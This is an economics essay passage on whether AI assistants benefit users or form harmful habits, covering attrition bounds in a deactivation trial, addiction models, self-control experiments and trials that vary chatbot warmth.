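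In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) developed a way to calculate how much this kind of dropout could bias a result. He was studying whether an American job-training programme raised wages, but he could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. His method, now known as Lee bounds, finds the largest and smallest effects that fit the data, given one assumption about who is missing.

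For the ChatGPT trial, the assumption is that everyone who would finish in the one-day group would also finish in the two-week group. With 100 people in each group, about 86 would finish in the two-week group and 74 in the one-day group, so about 12 of the 86 would have finished only because they were in the two-week group. The researchers can't tell which 12. Removing the 12 loneliest gives the most favourable estimate of the break's effect, and removing the 12 least lonely gives the least favourable.

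The share to remove is the gap in completion divided by the completion rate in the group that kept more people:

(0.859 − 0.743) / 0.859 ≈ 0.136

That comes to about 36 of the 263 people. If loneliness scores follow a normal distribution, cutting off the top 13.6% lowers the average of the rest by

φ(1.10) / (1 − 0.136) = 0.218 / 0.864 ≈ 0.25 SD

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and the top 13.6% lie more than 1.10 SDs above the average. Cutting off the bottom 13.6% raises the average by as much as cutting off the top 13.6% lowers it.

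| Assumption about the 36 extra finishers | Effect of the break on loneliness |
|---|---|
| They were the loneliest | −0.35 SD |
| They were average | −0.10 SD |
| They were the least lonely | +0.15 SD |

The possible bias is more than twice the size of the estimate, so these bounds can't rule out that the break had no effect on loneliness or increased it. The calculation is rough because the −0.10 estimate comes from a model that used all the surveys, including those from people who left before the end.

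Lee bounds can be narrower than this even when many outcomes are missing, because their width depends on the difference in missing answers between the arms. In the job-training study, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after random assignment, yet the bounds ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Even when the difference is big, the bounds on a large effect can exclude zero. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, one estimate of −5.0 had bounds of −7.0 and −3.3 after researchers trimmed 24% of one arm.

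The extremes are also unlikely. The World Bank's *Lee Bounds in Practice* recommends asking how believable they are in each case. To erase the effect, the 36 extra finishers would have to be 0.74 SD less lonely, on average, than the others who finished in their group (0.136 × 0.74 ≈ 0.10). That is a big difference to attribute to people who stayed for $80. But if they were only 0.2 SD less lonely, the estimate would shrink to about −0.07 SD and would no longer be statistically significant.

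Data from before the break can narrow the bounds, because much of the variation in loneliness predated it. Semenova (2020) shows in *Generalized Lee Bounds* that the upper and lower bounds would meet if earlier characteristics predicted the outcome perfectly. If loneliness before the break correlated at 0.8 with loneliness at the end, the possible bias would fall from 0.25 to about 0.15 SD, and the bounds would run from −0.25 to +0.05. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.92 for the bounds to exclude zero, which is very high for a questionnaire about feelings answered twice, three weeks apart.

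Even these bounds could be too optimistic. Some people might finish the one-day version but abandon the two-week version because they couldn't meet a deadline without AI, which would violate the assumption behind the method. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which a slight violation produces bounds of 0.02 to 1.46 although the true effect is zero. Assigning people within blocks, as Zhao and colleagues did, can also invalidate the standard calculation if the share assigned to treatment differs between blocks, according to *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026). This is probably a minor problem here, since the two groups were almost equal in size.

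### The reweighted estimates and the change of plan

Zhao and colleagues checked for bias from dropout by giving more weight to participants who finished and resembled those who had left. For example, if half the unemployed people in the one-day group had dropped out, each one who stayed would count twice. The reweighted estimates were similar in size and direction to the main ones.

This is good evidence against bias from characteristics the researchers recorded, but reweighting can't correct for those they didn't record. If two people had the same job, age and initial loneliness, and one stopped answering because she had just made new friends, reweighting would use the other person's answers in place of hers. The main model has the same limitation, because it assumes that people's missing answers would not have differed systematically from those of people with similar recorded information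 who stayed. Lee bounds don't need this assumption, which is why *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports them alongside results calculated by filling in the missing answers under a single assumption.

The reweighted analysis was also closer to the original plan. Before the trial, the researchers had registered a comparison of loneliness at the start and end of the break, adjusted for its starting level. For their main results, they instead used a model that included all the surveys and demographic characteristics. Both changes are reasonable ways to gain precision, and the results were consistent without the demographic characteristics. But with a p-value of 0.03, losing some precision could make the result nonsignificant. With 500 finishers and a correlation of 0.8 between starting and final loneliness, the planned comparison would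 give a p-value of about 0.06 for the same estimate of −0.10. An analysis can therefore agree in "magnitude and direction" without being statistically significant.

A research grant from OpenAI covered some of the participants' compensation. The researchers had already decided to study ChatGPT, and they report that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The finding is also unlikely to help OpenAI sell subscriptions.

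Another trial with equal pay and several thousand participants would resolve most of these doubts. No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, about two weeks after the paper came out. The University of Calgary has finished recruiting for *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, in which participants spend about two weeks moving between normal use, a block they can bypass and a full block. That study focuses on thinking, productivity and stress, and no results seem to be available yet. The closest large trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), added AI use instead of removing it. It found that asking French adults to have daily personal conversations with AI made them lonelier, but it didn't test whether practical use replaces time with other people.

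### What the participants would have charged

The screening question established only that each participant would accept $40 a week to stop using the assistant. The published results don't distinguish someone who would have stopped for $2 from someone who wanted at least $39. If loneliness fell mostly among people who would have stopped for $2, the low value they placed on the assistant would roughly match how little it did for their wellbeing. But if it fell mostly among those who wanted $39, the assistant would have added most to the loneliness of the people who valued it most.

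Zhao and colleagues also didn't ask participants to name a price again after the break, as Allcott and colleagues had done with Facebook users. Participants used AI less afterwards, perhaps because they had found they needed it less, because they had got out of the habit while valuing it as much as before, or because the study had made them feel they ought to cut down. A second price would have helped to separate these possibilities. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the registration for their French trial, Fréget and colleagues planned to measure both wellbeing and the payment people would need to give up personal conversations with AI for a week.

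## Habit, self-control and addictive preferences

The caterer's price of $50 for a month without her assistant shows that she doesn't want to lose it, but not why. The assistant may save her hours of work on quotes, or a year of using it may have made evenings without it uncomfortable, in which case much of the $50 would compensate her for that discomfort. A smoker might also want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes, but few people would take that as proof that smoking has improved the smoker's life.

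Economists have several accounts of habit-forming products, which differ on whether users foresee the habit and whether they can keep to their plans. A high willingness to accept (WTA) therefore means different things under different accounts.

### Users who foresee the habit

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually come from people planning ahead. In their model, a person's utility at any moment is

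u(y, c, S)

where c is how much she uses the habit-forming product, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock of past use. In its simplest form, the stock changes according to

change in S = c − dS

where d is the share of the stock that fades in each period. If someone uses an assistant for 60 minutes a day and a tenth of her stock fades daily, the stock settles at 600 minutes, where each day's use replaces what fades.

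A product is potentially addictive for a person if using it more now leads her to use it more later. Past use must make her want the next session more, but that isn't sufficient because she also considers the session's later effects. Becker and Murphy add the value of these effects to the money price to get the "full price". An extra session with an assistant may cost a subscriber nothing today but have a full price of $2 if it causes $2 worth of harm to her work next week. Addictions can also be beneficial, as in Becker and Murphy's examples of religion and jogging. An assistant might be a beneficial addiction if using it taught people skills that made later use more valuable.

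On this account, WTA correctly measures what the user would lose by stopping, because she has subtracted any harm she expects from carrying on. But it measures the loss to someone who already has the habit. Suppose a man starts talking to an assistant every night after his divorce, and a year later wants $50 to stop for a month. He would be $50 worse off without it that month, but he might be happier now if a friend had come to stay after the divorce and he had never started.

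Critics objected that the theory implies addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if someone stopped them. So a measure of an addict's wellbeing can be low, the price they put on what they are addicted to can be high, and both can be accurate. But Becker and Murphy count even people who care very little about the future as rational, so anyone who treats the price as a measure of welfare also has to accept how little weight such people give to their own later lives.

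### Users who can't keep to their plans

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, kept most of this model but changed how people weigh the present against the future. They used the beta-delta formula, in which a person at time t tries to maximise

Uₜ + β(δUₜ₊₁ + δ²Uₜ₊₂ + …)

The ordinary discount factor δ makes each period count a little less than the one before. A β below 1 further reduces the weight of everything after the present, which economists call present bias.

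Suppose the caterer wants to ask her assistant again one night whether her message to her sister sounded cold. The reassurance is worth $3 to her that night, but the lost sleep will cost her $4 the next day. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. When she plans her week on Sunday, both amounts are in the future, so β reduces them equally and she prefers to skip the session, which would leave her $1 worse off. When the night comes, β reduces only the next day's loss, to 0.7 × $4 = $2.80. That is less than $3, so she opens the assistant.

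Economists call people sophisticated if they know they will give in like this, and naive if they expect to follow their plans. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Gruber and Köszegi also describe smokers who tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. This makes sense only for someone who expects to be tempted, since a person who would keep to the limit anyway gains nothing from a penalty for exceeding it.

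The effect of present bias on WTA depends on when the person has to stop. If the caterer were offered money tonight to skip tonight's session, she would want at least 20 cents to give up something that leaves her $1 worse off. If she prices a month that starts tomorrow, and the payment also comes later, β applies equally to everything she is comparing and cancels out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users about a month "starting tomorrow morning", so present bias alone should not have raised their answers much.

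Naivety about self-control can raise the payment a user asks for to give up the assistant for a month. A naive user bases her price on the month she plans to have, in which she uses the assistant for quotes and goes to bed on time. A sophisticated user also takes into account the evenings when she will stay up late using it, so she asks for less or might even pay to lose access. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) reached a related conclusion about addiction in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*. They found that, in realistic settings, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addictions only if people are partly unaware of those problems.

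### Users who misjudge how the habit will change

People may also fail to allow for changes in the habit itself. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) models this as a form of projection bias. In its version of the formula, a user judging a future period puts weight α on today's stock of past use and 1 − α on the stock she will have by then.

A user with a high α starts using an assistant too readily because she ignores how attached she will become. Once she is an established user, she asks for too much money to stop because she ignores how quickly she would get used to going without it. Her WTA therefore measures what she would lose if the whole month without it felt like the first few days.

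### How $50 can mean a gain or a loss

Suppose the caterer asks for $50 to go four weeks without her assistant. She could arrive at that figure in any of these ways:

| Account | How she arrives at $50 | What keeping the assistant is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| She foresees the habit | $80 of help − $30 of harm that she correctly expects | +$50 |
| She is present-biased and naive | $50 of help with quotes, and no late-night sessions | $50 − (60 sessions × $1) = −$10 |
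| She misjudges how the habit will change | 4 weeks × $12.50 | $12.50 − $2.50 − $7.50 − $7.50 = −$5 |

In the second row, she plans to use the assistant only for work but also asks it for reassurance 15 times a week, losing $1 each time. In the last row, the first week without the assistant would be as bad as she expects. The habit would then fade, and she would be better off without the assistant by $2.50 in the second week and $7.50 in each of the last two. A one-week deactivation experiment would show that stopping harmed her, while a four-week experiment would show a small benefit.

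A valuation survey would record $50 in all three cases and add it to consumer surplus. Researchers therefore also need evidence about how people form and break the habit.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues collected such evidence for social media in 2020. They analysed data from 1,933 American adults who had installed an app that recorded their Android phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

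The researchers offered about a quarter of participants, chosen at random, $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. That is $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the bonus began | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks with the bonus | −56 minutes |
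| Next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | −12 minutes |

Participants continued to use social media less after the bonus ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. People who took full account of this would have cut down before the bonus began, because a weaker habit would have made the bonus easier to earn. Participants hardly cut down in advance, and most of the reduction came soon after the bonus was announced, when foresight should have had the least effect. In the second half of the period between the announcement and the start of the bonus, they reduced their use by about 2 minutes a day, compared with the 16 minutes that the model predicts for people with full foresight.

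Yet participants predicted quite accurately how much they would use the apps after the bonus ended. They seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge. So even if users can explain that an assistant is habit-forming, they may not take the habit into account when they name a price.

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a way to set daily time limits for each app. Some could override a limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and the rest could not override it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% set at least one that was strict enough to affect their usual use. In the last three weeks of the study, 78% still had such limits. Access to the feature reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, and participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

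Participants without a bonus or limits predicted their app use for the next three weeks. They underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for accuracy. This suggests that people are slightly naive about their self-control.

### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps. They start from the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, which was about 24 minutes a day, and assume that the limits removed all temptation. But use that results from temptation also strengthens the habit. By their estimates, a lasting extra minute of daily use builds up enough habit to add 0.49 minutes more, which adds more again. The long-run effect is

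24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 is 31% of 153.

Only the 24 minutes, or 16% of use, comes directly from the experiment. The doubling depends on the model, which doesn't fit all the results well. Under the model, the limits should have reduced use more as people's habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly. However, many people overrode their limits, so temptation probably causes more than 24 minutes directly. The study also took place early in the pandemic, with volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting limits. The 31% is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate for these participants, and it can't be carried over to AI assistants.

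Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Losing control over a third of one's use doesn't mean losing a third of its value. The model puts temptation at $1.09 an hour, meaning that people use the apps as if each hour were worth that much more than it is. The first minute beyond what a person would have chosen in advance therefore costs her almost nothing, and the last costs her at a rate of $1.09 an hour. The average is half of that, so the loss is

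½ × (24.3/60) hours × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day

or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. Allcott and colleagues put the total at about $20 billion a year for American social media users. They compare this with estimates of consumer surplus that range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for individual platforms. If these figures are roughly right, self-control problems reduce the benefits of social media without cancelling them out.

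The estimate leaves out any lasting effect of the habit on wellbeing, which the researchers couldn't measure. Over the three weeks of the bonus, an overall index of wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction, and there was no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### Tests for assistants

Researchers could run the same tests on users of assistants. The table shows what each account predicts, assuming that assistants are habit-forming.

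| Test | Foresees the habit | Present bias | Misjudges the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after a temporary bonus ends | Stays lower | Stays lower | Stays lower |
| Use before an announced bonus begins | Falls | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Demand for limits that are hard to override | None | Yes, if sophisticated | None |
| Predicted use compared with actual use | Right on average | Too low, if naive | Too low while the habit is growing, or right but ignored |
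| Price of the same future month, before and after a break | No change | Little change, unless the break reveals overuse | Falls |

A lasting reduction after a bonus can show that past use affects present use, but it can't tell us which account is right. The reduction might not even involve a habit in the usual sense. If the caterer discovers during the bonus period that her accounting software can draft quotes, she may keep using the assistant less afterwards because she prefers the software. The same could be true of the lower use that followed the two-week break from AI, so researchers should ask people what has replaced the assistant.

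Announcing the bonus in advance is more informative, because only people who act on their knowledge of the habit have a reason to cut down early. But it can't distinguish rational users from present-biased ones, since both can plan ahead. Gruber and Köszegi found that women reported smoking less after their state announced a cigarette tax increase, even before it took effect, but they could not tell from this whether the rational or the present-biased model was right.

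Users of assistants might also do the reverse and bring work forward. Cigarette sales rose after the same announcements, probably because people were stocking up. A caterer who knows she will soon be paid to use her assistant less could draft next month's menus now. Her use would then rise before the bonus even if she was trying to weaken the habit, so researchers should record what people use the assistant for as well as how much.

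Demand for limits is the best evidence of present bias, as long as the limit makes the tempting option harder to choose. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish such devices from quitting aids, which make it easier to go without. Anyone might want a quitting aid, such as better accounting software, but a lock on the assistant after 10 p.m. is useful mainly to someone who expects to break her own rule. A naive user doesn't expect to break it and so won't ask for a lock, which means that a lack of demand doesn't prove that people have no trouble with self-control.

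Naive users use the assistant more than they expect to, so comparing their predictions with their actual use can help identify them. But assistants are changing faster than Facebook was in 2020. If a new model can handle the caterer's tax return, she will use it more than she predicted without any lapse of self-control. To distinguish such lapses from the effects of a better model, researchers could ask people to predict their work use and late-night use separately, and ask how much they would like to use the assistant. Someone who wants to use it for 20 minutes a day, predicts 30 and uses it for 60 foresees only 10 of the 40 minutes she would rather not spend on it.

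For the price test, researchers need to ask about the same future month twice, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment. Simply comparing prices before and after a break isn't enough, because even someone with perfect foresight would ask for less money once her habit had weakened.

### Quiet hours and break reminders

Claude already has a feature that could provide some evidence about demand for limits. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced two optional settings, described in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). Users can choose quiet hours. If they open Claude during those hours, it reminds them that they set this time aside, and they have to click "Continue" to go on. They can also ask for a reminder after a chosen amount of daily use, which they can snooze or dismiss. Neither setting is a "hard lock", according to Anthropic's help page, *Set break reminders and quiet hours*.

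Turning on these settings is weak evidence of a self-control problem, because it is so easy to continue anyway and someone who loses track of time might want a reminder too. How people respond to the reminders would be more informative. If a user sets quiet hours from 10 p.m. and clicks "Continue" on most nights, her actions conflict with her plans, though she may sometimes have a good reason, such as a client who needs an answer by morning.

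Low uptake would also be hard to interpret. Only about 5% of people in the 2020 study already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them. But most of the others set limits once the researchers showed them how. Allcott and colleagues note that people rarely use the limits built into phones and apps, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Anthropic gives no uptake figures in either document.

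Anthropic could learn much more by randomly choosing some users to be invited to set quiet hours, and randomly varying how long they must wait after clicking "Continue". If a two-minute wait greatly reduced late-night use, passing temptation probably drove many of the sessions it prevented, since two minutes is a small obstacle for someone with an urgent task. Researchers could then ask users what they would pay to keep the delay, or how much they would need to be paid to accept it.

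Researchers would need to test quiet hours separately from the rest of Claude's Reflect dashboard, which also suggests ways to use Claude more efficiently. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the aim was to help people meet their goals faster and "hopefully get off of Claude" (*Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*). If people who received the whole dashboard used Claude less, they might have gained self-control or just finished their work sooner. The University of Calgary trial, which compares a block that people can bypass with a full block, could also help show how much it matters that people can override a limit.

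### Is it addiction or usefulness?

Many signs of addiction would also appear in someone who relies on a useful tool. A translator might use an assistant all day, feel anxious when it is down and go back to it after trying to work without it. She could then score highly on a questionnaire about withdrawal and relapse, as she might if the same questions were about her dictionary.

Such questionnaires can define the signs of addiction so broadly that most people show at least one. In the 2020 phone study, 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one component of moderate addiction, such as using their phone for longer than they intended, but only 19% thought that their phone made their life worse.

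Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, found the opposite mismatch with AI. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales of AI dependence. Participants described dependence as using AI constantly, using it to save effort and handing tasks over to it. The typical participant who reported being dependent strongly agreed that AI made life easier but disagreed that they used it to manage their feelings.

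This supports the view that people often say "dependent" when they mean that a tool is very useful, but it doesn't show that their dependence is harmless. Participants also described losing abilities and confidence, which could happen to someone who never feels a craving and keeps to every plan. Those who called themselves dependent were also more likely to report that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings influenced their use, so efficiency wasn't the only influence.

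Some people describe chatbot use that is closer to compulsion. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. People described escaping into role-play, becoming attached to a chatbot as a companion, and falling into "epistemic rabbit holes", with symptoms such as relapse and conflict with the rest of their lives. The researchers call cases relatively rare, but the study can't show how common the problem is because they found the posts by searching for terms such as "addiction". They also cite critics who see too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning to call this addiction.

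Shen and colleagues link users' dependence to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with very little effort. An assistant that drafts allergen sheets also fits that description, so ease alone can't distinguish a harmful product from a helpful one. Allcott and colleagues suggest a better test for individual features. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there, and engaging if they would want it both in advance and at the time. Researchers could ask the caterer on a Sunday whether she wants her assistant to end each answer with an offer to look at her message again, then see whether she accepts those offers at midnight.

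This test would find no problem with most of the translator's use, because she wants the assistant when she plans her week as well as when she works. It would also identify any use that she regrets. A single addiction score would not separate the two kinds of use.

### Which preferences should count

The tests so far assume that the person's plans are the right standard, which is a value judgment. Someone who plans on Sunday to spend every evening studying may underrate the pleasure of an unplanned hour of chat. This assumption becomes harder to defend if using the product changes the person's plans.

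Daniel, a hypothetical user, used to enjoy writing long letters to his grandchildren and would have refused a free tool to draft them. A year after his daughter set up an assistant for him, he finds writing slow and dull, and would want $50 to go without the assistant for a month. He may not have made any mistake. Perhaps he foresaw the change and disliked the idea, but no longer minds. He now thinks he has gained free time, though his earlier self would think he had lost something.

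In Becker and Murphy's model, Daniel has had the same utility function all along, and only his stock of past use has grown. We could therefore compare his life before and after if we knew how the stock itself affected his wellbeing. But Daniel makes each choice with the stock he has at the time, so his choices don't show whether he would be better off with a different one. Allcott and colleagues had the same problem with social media. They couldn't do a full welfare analysis because they couldn't separate the direct effect of past use from people's other reasons for using the apps.

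Judging by earlier preferences would protect people from products that create their own demand, but it would also count many good changes as harms. By this standard, a student who hated statistics until an assistant taught her to enjoy it would have been better off avoiding the subject.

Relying on later preferences respects the person who has to live with the result. But a product could then pass the test by making people want it, even if it did nothing else for them. People can also come to want something more without enjoying it more, so researchers should ask about both wanting and enjoyment.

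Reflective preferences are what Daniel would want after living with and without the assistant, understanding how it had changed him, and considering the choice when he had no letter due. They seem the best standard because they don't automatically favor either his old tastes or his new ones. Researchers could approximate them by having him write his own letters for a month, showing him letters from before and after he got the assistant, and then asking for his price again.

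Even then, his answer wouldn't be neutral, because a month of writing would have revived some of his old habit, just as a year with the assistant had weakened it. It therefore makes sense to ask him both during ordinary use and after the break. If he wanted about $50 both times and could explain why, we would have good reason to think the assistant benefits him. If his price fell to $5 after the break, most of the $50 probably reflected habit. If it fell only to $25 and he said he could see it both ways, his choices would not show whether the assistant benefits him. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank the two lives either, unless one of his answers rested on a mistake. Researchers should then report the range from $25 to $50 and say which preferences each figure represents.

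## Trials that assign people to use an assistant

To study how habits form, researchers have to ask people to use an assistant more than they otherwise would, because deactivation experiments begin after people have formed their habits. Researchers can also give everyone an assistant and randomly vary how it behaves. Several groups ran such trials in 2025 and 2026, mostly on companionship and personal advice. Some versions of an assistant changed what people wanted and whom they would turn to, but the trials found little effect on wellbeing over a few weeks.

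### Added use and total access

Suppose an assistant improves people's wellbeing by 0.06 SD if they use it for 5 minutes a day, by 0.20 SD at 60 minutes and by 0.17 SD at 90 minutes, compared with not using it at all. Three well-run trials could then find three different effects:

| Trial | What it would find |
|---|---|
| Take the assistant away from people who use it for 60 minutes | Access improves wellbeing by 0.20 SD |
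| Ask non-users to use it for 5 minutes | Use improves wellbeing by 0.06 SD |
| Ask people who use it for 60 minutes to use it for 90 | Extra use lowers wellbeing by 0.03 SD |

These users are much better off with the assistant than without it, although the last result might look like evidence that it harms them. Only the first trial estimates the total effect of access on established users.

A trial that varies the assistant's behaviour is even further from measuring that total, because it only compares versions of the assistant. If a friendly version improves wellbeing by 0.20 SD and a formal one by 0.15 SD, the difference is 0.05 SD. The difference would be the same if the friendly version lowered wellbeing by 0.15 SD and the formal one lowered it by 0.20 SD.

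A trial can also randomise a feature of the assistant that matters less than use itself. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a questionnaire. Ratings of how competent, useful and close the model seemed changed more with repeated exposure than with personalisation. But every group had the repeated exposure, so random assignment can't show what caused those changes, and participants might have rated anything differently by the fifth day.

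Assigned use also differs from the use people choose. The caterer opens her assistant when a client wants a quote, so a trial that had her chat for ten minutes at a set time would miss most of the benefit she gets from it. It would also miss the nights when she keeps asking about her message to her sister, because the researchers would decide when each session ended.

### People who chose to use a chatbot more

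*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of this kind, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned them to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations about anything they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

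The first version of the paper (March 2025) suggested that the engaging voice had helped with loneliness. In the revised version (October 2025), Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the modes or conversation types. About 327 people used each mode. If loneliness at the start and end correlated at 0.8, the margin of error for comparing two modes would be about 0.09 SD. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the two-week break from AI had (0.10 SD).

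The finding that drew the most attention was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users. The amount of time they spent was not randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but an event during the month, such as a partner moving out, could still explain both heavier use and more loneliness. Typical use was only about five minutes a day, which makes it less likely that the chatbot caused much of the difference.

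Loneliness also fell slightly on average over the four weeks. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so this could be an effect of the season or of taking part in a study. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, lead author Cathy Mengying Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, because the trial lacked such a group and did not control how long people used a chatbot.

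Following people for longer doesn't settle whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a study in *Psychological Science*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict connection.

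Researchers could test the effect of heavier use by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot for 5 or 30 minutes a day, or by including a group with no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people assigned to a companion chatbot with a control group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with only 183 participants, the margin of error would be around 0.2 standard deviations even after adjusting for people's starting scores. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues found that assigned personal conversations made people lonelier, so the smaller trial's null result offers little reassurance.

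### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may check a news app thirty times a day and enjoy it less each month. Liking is close to experienced utility, while wanting affects what people choose and so how much money they would require to stop. If an assistant increased wanting without increasing liking, users could require more money to give it up while getting less from it. Economic models of addiction allow for this, but they don't show whether it happens with assistants.

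For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the researchers had made more or less "relationship-seeking". A strongly relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. A relationship-avoiding version was formal and impersonal.

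To control this, the researchers trained a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. They then added a multiple of it while the model ran:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The five versions had λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In tests, steered models kept their style when simulated users asked them to act more like a tool, a request that could undo a simpler written instruction to be friendly. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

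The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures below run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
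| Feeling connected and understood, average over the month | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

"Engaging" here refers to a rating. The schedule fixed how often people talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether people would have chosen to use the warmer versions more.

About half of the fall from 11 points to 4 came from lower ratings of the relationship-seeking models, which dropped by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points over the 19 sessions after the first. The rest came from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding models, which rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 points over the same sessions.

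Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all models, and somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones. The positive and negative versions are 1.5 units of λ apart on average, so the published estimate implies that the gap widened by about 0.9 points a week. The difference in the rate of increase only just reached significance (p = 0.045). At the end of the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models also reported being more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers.

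### How far sadness measures wanting

The measure of wanting was a single statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People can be sad that something enjoyable has ended without wanting more of it, so the answer may partly reflect liking. Participants were also earning £12 an hour, and some may have been sad to lose a pleasant paid task.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the meaning of the question changed. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant finished until Monday, but in the fourth it meant finished for good. Some of the apparent growth in wanting may therefore come from this change. It can't explain why the relationship-seeking models produced more sadness overall, since everyone answered the same question, but it does weaken the evidence that attachment kept building.

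Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time, yet 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for a moderately relationship-seeking model, but it was also fairly high for the coldest one, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly overall. Participants may have had different reasons for saying goodbye. Of those who did so with the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

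To judge whether 44% was high, the researchers compared it with a separate study in which 1,506 people had talked to the AI once. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% did so after the single session. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. People who signed up for a month of daily conversations may have been more sociable towards AI from the start, so the comparison can't show that repeated exposure caused the difference.

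The researchers did assign models randomly within the single-exposure study, where a relationship-seeking model had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship about five weeks later (+1.3 points). Changing what people want seems to take more than one conversation, though this conclusion again relies partly on comparing two groups that might have differed anyway.

The researchers also estimated whether each person's wanting and liking had risen or fallen over the month:

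| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
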